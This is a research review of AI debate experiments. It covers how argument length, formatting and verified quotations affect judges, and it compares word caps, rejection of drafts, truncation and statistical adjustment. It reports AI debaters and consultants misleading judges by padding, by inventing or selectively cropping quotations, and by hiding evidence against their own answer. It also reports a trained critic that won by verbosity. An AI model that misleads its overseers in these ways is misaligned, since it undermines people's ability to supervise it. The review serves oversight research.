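# Word limits and verified quotes versus statistical adjustment for length and style in AI debate experiments

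## Why argument length is a problem in debate experiments

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two AI debaters argue for different answers to a question and a weaker or less informed judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for future models whose work no human can check directly, on questions for which nobody has an answer key. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to attack, so that a debater with a motive to find flaws in the other side's case would find them and show them to the judge.

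Experimenters test that hope on questions they already know the answers to. They measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. This measure is informative only to the extent that the content of the arguments decides the verdict. Both human and machine judges often prefer the longer of two arguments even when its content is no better, which researchers call verbosity bias. Formatting and tone can sway them as well. A debater may therefore win by writing more, so experimenters have to work out why a debater won. The two main ways to deal with this are to restrict what debaters write, or to let them write freely and correct the verdicts afterwards with statistics.

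### A story the judge cannot read

Much of the practical knowledge about length in AI debates comes from one experiment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) needed a task on which the debaters would know more than the judge, so they hid a text from the judge. Their questions came from a reading-comprehension dataset introduced in *QuALITY* (2021). Writers composed ten questions on each long passage, and other people then answered them, some with a time limit and some without.

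Khan and colleagues took only science-fiction stories from this collection, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that a judge was unlikely to have read them. They kept a question if every reader without a time limit answered it correctly but fewer than half of those given only 45 seconds with the text did. They reduced the four answer choices to two, the right one and the wrong one that readers rated most tempting.

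The debaters could read the story, which had a median length of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), but the judge could not. Because of this information asymmetry, the judge can be as capable as the debaters, or even the same model, and still be the weaker party. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote at the same time and could see the earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked for the judge which quotations were genuine. The judge then read the transcript and chose between the debaters.

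For comparison, the team ran consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Every question had two consultancies, one arguing for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes consultancy as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, where the person giving the feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

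Model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Accuracy rose to 54% and 78% with a consultant, and to 76% and 88% with a debate.

Those numbers date from early 2024, when GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest debater in the experiment, and later results for debate are less encouraging. In the 2024 follow-up by Kenton and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy on all nine tasks, but when the judge and debaters had the same information, it did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues also say consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) supports this for claims about Covid and climate, where confidently wrong consultants sharply lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge. *Debate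 Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and reports a finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

### The tournament of long and short arguments

Measuring judge accuracy requires an answer key. To compare debaters without one, Khan and colleagues had them compete and gave them Elo ratings, as chess federations do. Elo ratings are fitted so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. If the opponent's rating is d points higher, the predicted chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. This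 is equivalent to Elo, with strength equal to 10^(rating/400). Because some answers are easier to defend than others, the team had each pair of debaters debate twice, swapping answers, and averaged the results.

This kind of rating measures how persuasive a debater is to a particular judge. The calculation does not use the correct answer, so anything that helps persuade the judge raises the rating.

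Argument length became a practical problem when Khan and colleagues tried to improve their debaters. In one technique, critique-and-refinement, a second model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it. The rewritten arguments won more often than the baseline, but they were also often much longer because the debater had worked the criticisms in. The team could not tell whether the arguments had become stronger or the judge just favoured longer ones.

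One tournament tested how argument length affects ratings. It had six players, because Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each played in three versions, told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. The players debated 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Ratings rose with the word target.

Longer arguments won, but the reason is less clear. The team interpreted the result as a preference for long arguments over "shorter, more truthful responses", but ratings record only wins, and extra words can give the judge useful information in this task. A judge who cannot see the story learns about it only from what the debaters report, and 300 words can hold more quotations than 100. Judge accuracy at each length, or a test with arguments padded with empty words, would have helped to separate the explanations. The team concedes that bias and argument quality are hard to separate. For the main experiments,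 it asked for about 100 words and discarded arguments outside a range of 70 to 150.

The paper's most hopeful result is that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. If debaters could raise their ratings just by writing more, this result would be much weaker evidence that truth has an advantage in debate.

Researchers who rank chatbots face the same problem. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that splits an answer's win rate into a part that does not depend on length and a part that reflects how much information the answer carries. In that analysis, most of the advantage of long answers came from the information. If debates work similarly, some of the advantage in the tournament was deserved.

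### How strong the bias is in newer judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025, all newer than GPT-4-Turbo, on fifty pairs of answers. In each pair, a model had expanded a short answer without adding facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, which indicates a strong preference for padding. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12.

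In a companion test, Soumik instead cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and asked the judges to choose between the full and cut versions. All five judges picked the full version at least 88% of the time. They can evidently recognise useful length, but some of them also reward padding.

The numbers are rough because there were only fifty pairs. A score of −0.12 means the shorter text won six more verdicts than the longer one, which could easily be chance. In sixteen pairs the expanded version came out shorter than the original, so the score is based on actual length rather than on which text was meant to be longer. The scores also changed with the prompt. When the judges had to reason step by step, Claude's score moved to +0.06 and GPT-4o's went from −0.04 to +0.26.

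Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reported a far more reassuring figure in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and computed the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It stayed below 0.011 for every judge. The 21 judges include all five of Soumik's models, so the two measures can be compared on the same models.

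| Judge | Soumik: padding score, plain prompt | Soumik: padding score, step-by-step prompt | Norman and colleagues: length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 0.0035 |

The judges that favored padded answers look completely neutral in the last column. One likely reason is that Norman and colleagues used ordinary chatbot answers. The longer answer is sometimes better and sometimes worse, and these differences in quality can hide a preference for length. They also used a single judging prompt, and they limit their claim accordingly. Soumik tried to keep the content the same and change only the length. This padding test seems closer to debate, because a debater who wants to win has a reason to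 pad. But neither study used debates, in which an opponent can point out that a long argument contains very little.

Formatting may be a bigger problem than length. When two answers had the same content but only one used headings, bullet points and bold type, four of Soumik's five judges favoured the formatted one by 0.40 to 0.76 on the same scale.

### Longer, or better argued?

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 human judges one AI debate each, about a detective story with a known culprit. In some debates, a model had rewritten one side's arguments to be wordier. Verdicts moved towards the wordier side by 11.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.8 to 22.3) narrowly included zero. When this manipulation was pooled with three others, such as added jargon, the shift was 8.6 points and statistically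 distinguishable from zero.

Two design choices probably enlarged the effect. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had already swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent was answering the original argument and could not object to the padded one.

The wordier side got an additional reason for its accusation as well as more words, which further complicates the comparison. The choice between constraint and adjustment here depends on the distinction between confounders and mediators. A *confounder* affects both the thing being compared and the verdict, and so distorts the comparison. A *mediator* is something through which a cause acts.

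The causal role of length depends on the question, even when the debates are the same. If we ask whether longer arguments win, an additional reason is a confounder, because it makes an argument longer and may also persuade the judge in its own right. Part of the apparent effect of length is then due to the reason. Length is instead a mediator if we ask whether an additional reason wins debates, because stating the reason takes words, and a judge who is impressed by words will be persuaded partly by the added length.

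Removing a confounder gives a cleaner answer, but removing a mediator takes away part of the effect under study. That is reasonable if the extra words only impressed the judge, but it discards a legitimate part of the effect if the judge needed them to understand the reasoning. Length was a mediator of this kind for Khan and colleagues' refined arguments, because refinement could win partly by making arguments longer.

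### Two remedies and three questions

One remedy is to restrict the debate before the verdict, by capping the words in each argument, having a program check the quotations, limiting how much of the source the debaters may show, or fixing the number of turns. A tight word cap prevents large differences in length, so nobody has to estimate how strong the judge's bias is. But it also changes what the debaters write, and a good case may not fit. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic without word limits in 2026, it grew long-winded and won on almost every problem. Word limits stopped this but left the critic less space to explain itself.

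The other remedy is to adjust the results statistically after the debate. Debaters write as they like, and once the judge has decided, the experimenter fits a model that predicts verdicts from who was debating and how the arguments differed in length, then removes the estimated effect of length. The method comes from chatbot evaluation, where Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate in 2024. It can also adjust for bold type or bullet points if the experimenter can measure them. It cannot change what the judge read, and its use on debates is so far mostly an extrapolation from chatbot rankings.

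The better remedy depends on what the experimenter wants to find out. Someone who trains debaters may want to know which debater is better. Length bias distorts that comparison. In the six-player tournament, more talkative players got higher ratings, so the ranking partly reflected talkativeness.

Someone choosing a method of supervision wants to know which protocol makes judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues measured this in debates between two copies of the same model. Two copies with the same instructions should write about the same amount, so a judge's preference for the longer side should have little effect. The total amount of text may still affect accuracy. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had small open models argue for a true and a false answer under equal limits of 30 to 300 words. For most of the models, confident wrong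 verdicts were least common at around 90 to 120 words. This suggests that length can still mislead judges when both sides have the same limit. Only the false side was told to be persuasive, however, so that range may not hold for debates in which both sides try to win.

People invented debate to find out whether a particular verdict is right, and a length correction estimated over hundreds of debates is of limited help with that. An experimenter may know that judges favour the longer side by ten points on average and still not know whether a particular judge would have ruled differently on a particular question if the shorter argument had been a hundred words longer.

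## How word caps are enforced and what they hold fixed

Language models often miss a requested length, so an experimenter who caps the words in each argument also needs a way to enforce the cap. The experimenter can tell the debater to be brief, discard arguments of the wrong length and generate new ones, truncate long arguments, or train the debater with a penalty for going over. The judge reads different text under each method, even if the cap is the same.

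### Asking, discarding, cutting and penalising

The simplest way to apply a word limit is to state it in the prompt. The debater then tries to make its case in about that many words, perhaps by keeping its best quotation and dropping the next best. The instruction affects every argument, including those that would have been short enough anyway, but debaters may not follow it. Khan and colleagues got consistent lengths only after repeating the limit just before the debater started writing, even though it was already in the opening instructions. When they let critics make five points about a draft, the debaters worked in all five and ignored the limit, so the team restricted critics to two points and 150 words.

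With rejection, the debater writes several complete drafts, and a program counts the words in each and discards those that are too long or too short. Drafts that pass go to the next stage unedited. The discarded drafts are wasted work, and the experimenter needs a fallback in case no draft passes.

With truncation, a program cuts the argument off at the limit. This always enforces the limit and needs no second draft, but it may leave the judge with half a sentence, and it removes anything the debater had saved for the end. Truncation also does nothing about arguments that are too short.

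A reward penalty is only available to experimenters who train their debaters. In its simplest form, the reward for one argument is

reward = v − λ × max(0, n − L)

where v is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, n is the number of words, L is the cap and λ is the price of each extra word. Over many debates, training makes arguments within the cap more likely, and the judge reads them uncut. However, a debater can still profit from breaking the rule. Suppose λ is 0.002, so that ten extra words cost 0.02. If those words raise the chance of winning by three percentage points, they are worth 0.03 on average, and training will favour writing them.

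When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters in 2026, the reward they tracked combined the judge's verdict with any penalties for exceeding the word limit and for formatting. A rising reward can therefore mean that a debater is winning more often, or only that it is breaking the limit less often.

### A target of 100 words and a range of 70 to 150

Khan and colleagues stated a word limit in the prompt, rejected arguments that exceeded it, and kept truncation as a fallback. The prompt told debaters not to exceed 100 words, which it described as roughly a short paragraph and one quotation. It also banned closing summaries, which the team thought wasted words. The limit covered only the argument, not the reasoning that the debater first wrote in a private scratchpad hidden from the judge.

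The number of drafts depended on how the team tried to make the debater more persuasive. Their most successful technique was best-of-N sampling, in which a debater writes N arguments and a judge-like model selects the one it rates most persuasive. The program drew three drafts for every argument it needed, so a debater using best-of-16 sampling wrote 48. It then kept the drafts that had between 70 and 150 words and correctly marked the argument's start and end.

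If fewer than 16 drafts passed, the program filled the remaining places with rejected drafts and truncated those that were too long. When the cut fell inside a quotation, the program closed the quotation so that it could still check the fragment against the story. It also added a visible note about the truncation. Truncation cannot fix a draft that is too short, such as one of 50 words, so an argument below the minimum could occasionally reach the judge.

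The fallback affects debaters that need few arguments more than those that need many. Suppose that half of all drafts pass, independently of one another. A debater that needs one argument writes three drafts, and all three fail 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A debater that needs 16 writes 48, of which 24 pass on average, and fewer than 16 pass less than 1% of the time. When that happens, only a few of its 16 candidates are rejects, and the selecting model may well choose one that passed.

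A pass rate of one half is pessimistic. If 90% of drafts passed, all three drafts from the debater with three would miss the range only once in a thousand arguments. But when drafts often miss the range, debaters that sample fewer drafts will send the judge more truncated text, which may make them look less persuasive than they are. Part of the apparent benefit of best-of-N would then come from the word filter.

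### Differences that survive the cap

Khan and colleagues chose the range of 70 to 150 words to accommodate what the models could do, after checking how closely each debater kept to its target. GPT-4-Turbo's arguments clustered tightly around the requested length. Claude 2.1's were also centred on it in most cases, but they varied much more, and some ran 70 words over. A narrower range would have made the arguments more equal in length, but many more of Claude's drafts would have been rejected.

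The limits of 70 and 150 words still allow one argument to be more than twice as long as another. Over three rounds, a judge could read 450 words from one side and 210 from the other. The maximum gap of 80 words per argument is close to the 100-word steps between word targets in the six-player tournament, where ratings rose with the target.

Such extreme debates should be rare, since chance variation partly averages out over three rounds, but a consistent difference in length between the debaters does not. If one debater usually writes 130 words per round and its opponent 90, the judge reads 390 words from the first and 270 from the second, a difference of 44%. The filter accepts the 130-word arguments even though the debater was instructed to stay under 100 words.

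Debaters that refined their drafts after criticism tended to write more words than the others, even with the filter on. The results of the main tournament, which had 20 debaters, suggest that this helped them little. One version of GPT-4-Turbo revised each argument using the most helpful of 16 critiques. It won 50.4% of debates against plain GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, which is indistinguishable from an even match. It won only 41.4% against a version that picked the best of eight arguments. Claude 2.1 gained slightly more from refinement, winning 54.4% against its plain version when it chose between two critiques.

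The near-tie for GPT-4-Turbo fits the suspicion that refined arguments won in the team's early, uncapped experiments because they were longer. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the team kept changing its prompts and models between those experiments and the tournament. The cap may also have removed a real benefit of refinement, if a good answer to a criticism needs more than 150 words. A cleaner test would have compared the same refined and plain debaters, arguing against each other, with and without the filter.

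### Which arguments get through

Telling a debater the word limit can produce different content from rejecting drafts that exceed it, even when the resulting arguments are the same length. Suppose the best case for an answer needs two quotations and an explanation of how they fit together, about 180 words. A debater told to write 100 words will try to compress this case, perhaps by trimming both quotations and reducing the explanation to a clause. A debater that hasn't been told the limit will write the 180-word version in most of its drafts, and the filter will discard them. The judge will then read one of the few drafts that happen to make a simpler case.

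Let p(a | q) be the probability that a debater writes argument a on question q, and let n(a) be the number of words in a. Instructing the debater to write 100 words changes the distribution to p(a | q, "write 100 words"), in which any argument may be more or less likely than before. Rejecting arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150 changes it to p(a | q, 70 ≤ n(a) ≤ 150), which removes some arguments and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Rejection therefore does not make the debater better at writing briefly.

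This selection matters more when fewer drafts pass. If 95 out of 100 pass, the judge sees roughly what the debater normally writes, but if only 20 pass, the judge sees an unusual sample and the rating reflects both the debater and the filter. In Khan and colleagues' set-up, the instruction already brought most drafts near the target, so the selection was probably mild. Claude 2.1 missed the target more often than GPT-4-Turbo, however, so the same filter would have discarded more of its drafts, particularly the long ones.

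Any cap can also favour one side of a question. A wrong answer may rest on a single suggestive quotation, while the right one follows from several hints scattered through the story and so takes more words to defend. The team reviewed the human-judged debates that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 14% of them the right answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Their analysis does not show that the cap caused these errors, but a tight cap is most likely to hurt the side defending the right answer on questions like these.

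### Short and long debates with human judges

Khan and colleagues ran their first four experiments with human judges without enforcing any word limit. In the fifth, which began on 30 November 2023, they tested the effect of length directly, using 32 questions and collecting 578 judgements. Every argument had 80 to 110 words in the short condition and 300 to 350 in the long condition. The longest permitted argument was 38% longer than the shortest in the short condition and 17% longer in the long one, so both ranges are proportionally much narrower than 70 to 150 words.

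Because every argument within a condition had the same length range, the experiment could test whether people judge more accurately when they have more to read, but not whether they favour the longer side. The six-player tournament did put long arguments against short ones, but with a model as judge. The human test is therefore not grounds for dismissing the length effect in the tournament.

The team discusses its human judges' accuracy across experiments rather than by argument length. In debates between GPT-4 models, accuracy in every experiment was between 86% and 92% when the judge read the transcript without asking questions. If accuracy for both argument lengths falls within this range, tripling the length changed it by at most six percentage points.

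A difference of that size could easily have been chance. The experiment also included consultancies, so each combination of length and protocol had about 145 judgements if they were evenly divided. With accuracy around 88%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 7.5 points. The true margin is wider because many of the judgements concerned the same questions. The results can rule out a large drop in accuracy when people read only 100 words at a time, but not a modest one.

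After the fourth experiment, 16 of the 21 judges completed a survey. Nine of them (56%) said that longer debate arguments were easier to judge, and six (38%) said that length made no difference. The sample is small, and the judges had seen only debates without enforced limits, in which length could vary along with the quality of the arguments.

Readers may find a padded argument easier to judge because it repeats its main point, yet still judge it incorrectly. But 81% of the respondents also said they relied mostly on quotations, so they may have liked longer arguments for the evidence in them, and the survey results don't show which explanation is right.

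### Length rules in other debate studies

Kenton and colleagues adapted Khan and colleagues' prompts for their 2024 study but did not adopt their filter. They told debaters and consultants to stay within 150 words per turn to "potentially limit verbosity bias". The prompt states this limit near the beginning and again at the end, but sets no minimum. In a sample debate about anatomy, one opening argument is only 81 words long. Such an instruction allows a larger gap between the two sides than a filter with a lower bound. The size of the gap depends on the debaters. In most of this study both sides were the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and probably had similar habits. The tournament that compared five different debaters was more exposed to differences in length, although each debater wrote only an opening argument.

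Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also started from these prompts, but their version asks debaters to be concise without setting a word limit. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on debates against itself about the same kind of hidden story, with two speeches per side. In the published transcripts, speeches stop in the middle of a sentence or even a word, which suggests that the software cut them off at a fixed length.

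When a hard cut is the only effective limit, a model can pad its speech until the cut, as one of these speeches shows. The model that wrote it had been trained on existing debate transcripts but not yet against itself. The speech makes its case in the first 130 or so of its roughly 200 words, then repeats the same two sentences until it breaks off partway through "reveals". Its opponent also kept writing until the cut, so the two sides were nearly equal in length, closer than Khan and colleagues' filter guarantees, but much of the text was filler.

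This near-equality helps in interpreting the training results. The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before self-play. If most speeches reached the cutoff, as they did in this example, the trained debater cannot have won by writing more. It must have used the same space differently, but the cutoff does not show whether it gave the judge better information or persuaded the judge in some other way.

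Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not settled on a common rule for word limits. Agarwal and Khanna set equal limits for both sides, while Kenton and colleagues put the limit into the training reward. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* defines its debates by turns, with the two debaters and then the judge speaking in a fixed order for three rounds. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) varies the number of rounds and whether the debaters speak at the same time, but does not list a word limit among its settings. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models its debates on Kenton and colleagues' 2024 set-up.

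*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) deals with style by telling debaters in their prompt that the judge will ignore speaking style, rhetoric and presentation. This may discourage debaters from relying on them, but it does not make the judge any less susceptible. Another rule in the same prompt probably makes speeches longer, because debaters must address every major opposing argument, and any they leave unanswered counts as conceded.

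The study had a jury of AI judges decide 60 debates between different models. The jurors were unanimous in only 38.3% of their decisions, and there was no answer key to check them against. The study's main conclusions therefore rest on how confident the debaters were of winning, which a judge's preference for long speeches cannot distort directly. That preference could distort a ranking based on wins, so an experimenter who ranks debaters that way would need to know the actual length of the speeches as well as the limit set in the prompt.

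## Verified quotes and limits on quoted text

Equal word limits do not stop debaters from inventing scenes, and a judge who cannot see the story does not know whether either account of it is true. Experimenters therefore ask debaters to quote the story and have a program check the quotations, so the judge has some text that neither debater made up.

### How a program checks a quotation

Khan and colleagues told debaters to put each quotation between a pair of tags. Once a debater has written an argument, a program strips punctuation and converts capitals to lower case in both the tagged text and the story. It marks the quotation as verified if it finds an exact match in the story, and as unverified otherwise. It ignores everything outside the tags, including passages in ordinary quotation marks. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

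Suppose an invented story contains the sentence "The captain lowered the visor and did not answer, because the radio was dead." The question is why the captain ignored the crew, and the two answers are anger and a broken radio. The debater who has to argue for anger might try any of these quotations:

| What the debater writes | What the program does | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| With tags: "the captain lowered the visor, and did not answer" | Strips the extra comma and finds the words in the story | Verified |
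| With tags: "The captain lowered his visor and did not answer" | Finds no match, because the story has "the visor" | Unverified |
| Without tags: "The captain glared at the crew" | Does not check it | No mark |

The unverified quotation here is a harmless slip, but a completely invented one would get the same mark. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes an earlier checker that was strict in the same way. To tell slips from inventions in their statistics, Khan and colleagues counted a quotation as fake only if it was more than seven words long and shared no sequence of words with the story.

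Exact matching stops a debater from splicing distant phrases together. "The captain ... did not answer" fails because the words are not consecutive in the story. But if the program ignores punctuation, a debater can still change the meaning of some lines. If a sailor in the story asks "The captain is angry?", a debater can quote the line as a statement and the program will verify it. Very short quotations also pass easily, since a single word such as "angry" matches if it occurs anywhere in the story, whoever it describes.

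The word filter discards drafts of the wrong length, but the quote checker only labels quotations as verified or unverified. An invented quotation stays in the argument, and the label helps only if the judge takes it into account. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite the instructions, and they revised the judge's prompt to reduce this. Experimenters could instead delete unverified quotations or reject any draft that contains one, but they would then lose some good arguments because of a single misquoted word.

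The marks also influence which arguments reach the judge. In best-of-N sampling, the program checked the quotations before the selecting model rated the drafts, so a draft with failed quotations could lose to one whose quotations had passed. This may partly explain why debaters that used best-of-N sampling had more verified quotations on average than plain versions of the same models. Debaters that refined their drafts after criticism also had more on average, and their critics had instructions to look for quotations that would fail the check.

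Stronger debaters generally used longer, verified quotations, while weaker ones invented and repeated quotations more. Claude models quoted most often but used shorter quotations, and GPT-4-Turbo had the smallest share of unverified quotations. Khan and colleagues think this reliability is probably one reason GPT-4-Turbo was more persuasive than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. But these models differ in many other ways, so accurate quoting may simply be correlated with general ability.

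### Debates with only quotations

To find out how much the quotations mattered, Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in which the debaters could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo played both roles, with best-of-16 sampling when it was debating.

The judge was most accurate when it read only quotations, less accurate when it read both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it read only arguments, because the side with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. The order was the same in debate and consultancy.

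The quotations-only format tightly restricts style, because debaters who can only quote have little opportunity to pad, flatter or format. It made a model judge more accurate. Ethan Perez and colleagues had tested a similar format in 2019, with debaters who could only select relevant statements from a text.

Khan and colleagues nevertheless kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read and it is closer to how people use language models. Some answers, such as those that rest on scattered hints, are also hard to establish by quotation alone. When the team reviewed its human judges' mistakes, it attributed 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates partly to this difficulty.

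The comparison does not isolate the effect of the checker, because the arguments-only format removed both the quotations and their marks, and the drop in accuracy could come from losing either. A fourth format, with quotations but no marks, would have shown how much the judge gained from knowing that the quotations were genuine. The test also used a single model as both debater and judge, and human judges might rely more on the explanations.

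### Genuine quotations that mislead

In the example about the captain, the verified quotation stops just before "because the radio was dead". Every quoted word is in the story, but a judge who reads only the quotation could reasonably conclude that the captain was angry. The checker does not control which passages a debater picks, how the debater interprets them, or what the debater leaves out.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a general weakness of methods for supervising AI, which is that framing can affect how a person interprets truthful evidence. A protocol may therefore ensure that every report is accurate, and even produce the right verdict, without controlling what else the transcript conveys.

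More recent quote checkers have the same limit. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) introduces ScamCourt, a system in which a prosecution and a defence argue over whether an online video is a scam. The program verifies a text quotation if it is an unbroken excerpt from the source, and a reference to a video frame if that frame exists. A debater can therefore cite a real frame and misdescribe it. ScamCourt's judge can check the description against the original video, whereas a judge who cannot read the story under debate has to rely on the opposing debater to object.

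An opponent can often correct a misleading quotation easily. In the example, the debater arguing for the broken radio only has to quote the rest of the sentence. A consultant has no opponent, and because of this the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were wrong more often in consultancies (22%) than in debates (12%). In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. These consultants picked quotations that made their answer plausible and avoided those that would have refuted it. When no contrary evidence appeared, the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it didn't exist.

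An opponent helps only if it finds the right passage, and the AI debaters often didn't. Poor choice of quotations by the debater with the right answer contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates. Often that debater did not use a line in the story that clearly proved the right answer or refuted the other side's claim. Debaters also wasted space by repeating quotations from earlier rounds. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, the debater with the right answer had not responded adequately to its opponent. These shares overlap because one wrong verdict can have several causes.

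Checking quotes makes it less useful to invent them, so the result depends more on how well each side searches the text, which is a more relevant skill than writing at length. But the wrong side can still win, since a debater who searches well can also find the most persuasive misleading passage.

### Limits on how much a debater may quote

If debaters could quote without limit, they could show the judge the whole story. The judge would then know as much as they do, and the experiment would no longer test whether debate helps someone who cannot examine all the evidence.

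Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) therefore limited quotations separately from the rest of the text in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their main experiment used human judges and human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions came from the same collection of science-fiction stories that Khan and colleagues later used. Michael and colleagues left out questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences, so that a single quotation would rarely settle a debate.

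A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotations. A consultant had double both limits, so the maximum per round was the same in the two protocols. The average story had 27,700 characters, so two debaters could quote at most 1.8% of it per round and would have needed about 55 rounds to quote all of it. The software highlighted genuine quotations and listed them beside the transcript in story order, which gave the judge some of the context that a bare quotation lacks.

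The judge could ask questions in every round and decided when to stop. To discourage judges from waiting for more and more of the story, the team scored them by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue.

The team also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, for a total of 413 sessions. Repeated quotations do not count towards the characters in this table:

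| Who argued | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round, out of 500 | Share of quoted text that was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, debate | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 3% |
| Humans, consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 2% |
| GPT-4, debate | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 35% |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 26% |

With human debaters, judges were more accurate in debates, where both sides quoted the story, than in consultancies, where only one side did, even though they saw less of the story in debates (3.5% against 5.8%). The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, even though the software had verified their quotations.

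Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote more because nobody challenges what they say, so judges have little reason to believe an unsupported claim. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent cannot refute it, and the debater can save the quotation for another point.

In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the side with the right answer had not presented important evidence when it was needed. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Both shares are lower than those for Khan and colleagues' AI models, but each is based on only about two dozen wrong verdicts, and the two teams classified the errors separately. The quote limit probably did not cause most of the omissions, because human debaters used less than three quarters of their allowance on average.

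GPT-4 used only about a quarter of its quotation allowance, so the limit is unlikely to have constrained it. It repeated itself so much that judges struggled to get new quotations from it. Judges were no more accurate in its debates than in its consultancies, but they might have done better if it had used more of its allowance. A cap on quotations doesn't ensure that a debater shows judges enough of the text.

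Michael and colleagues limited quotations to a third of a full turn, which is in some tension with the three-format experiment, where Khan and colleagues' model judge did best when it read only quotations. Khan and colleagues set no separate limit on quotations, but every quoted word counted toward the word cap. Someone who mainly wants accurate verdicts has good reason to allow more quotation, but a limit makes more sense for someone who wants to know how debate would work when there is far too much evidence for the judge to read.

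Radhakrishnan tried a third policy, setting no limit on quoted text but monitoring how much the debater quoted. The debater, a version of Claude 2, wrote one argument for each answer without seeing the opposing argument. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the winning argument and penalised the losing one according to the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers. Radhakrishnan would have added a penalty or a limit if the amount of quoted text had risen dramatically or a debater had tried to quote the whole passage, but the amount stayed roughly constant.

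The debater's Elo rating rose during training, but the debater did not quote much more, so extra quotation is unlikely to explain the gain. Measuring the amount of quoted text therefore partly served the purpose of a limit. However, the results stop at training step 50, and a debater under more pressure to win might still learn that quoting more helps.

The judge was also trained, and its accuracy on 500 questions not used in training rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Radhakrishnan pooled the results of all debaters at each stage of the judge's training, so this gain came from the judge and not from better arguments or quotations. Stronger debaters had no strong effect on accuracy. A judge trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%.

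### Why regression cannot replace a quotation

Experimenters can let debaters write as much as they like and estimate the effect of length afterwards. No later adjustment can replace quote checking, because the judge needs the information from verified quotes before deciding.

Suppose neither debater in the example about the captain can quote the text. One writes that the captain was angry and the other that the radio was dead, both fluently and in exactly 100 words. Because the lengths are equal, a length correction changes nothing, and the judge still has to guess. A verified quotation of the full sentence would settle the question.

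Information theory makes the point more general. Let Y be the right answer, T the transcript and V′ a verdict that someone has adjusted statistically. The adjustment uses the judge's original verdict and measurements of the transcript, such as the word counts. If the judge knows nothing about the story except what is in the transcript, then

I(Y; V′) ≤ I(Y; T)

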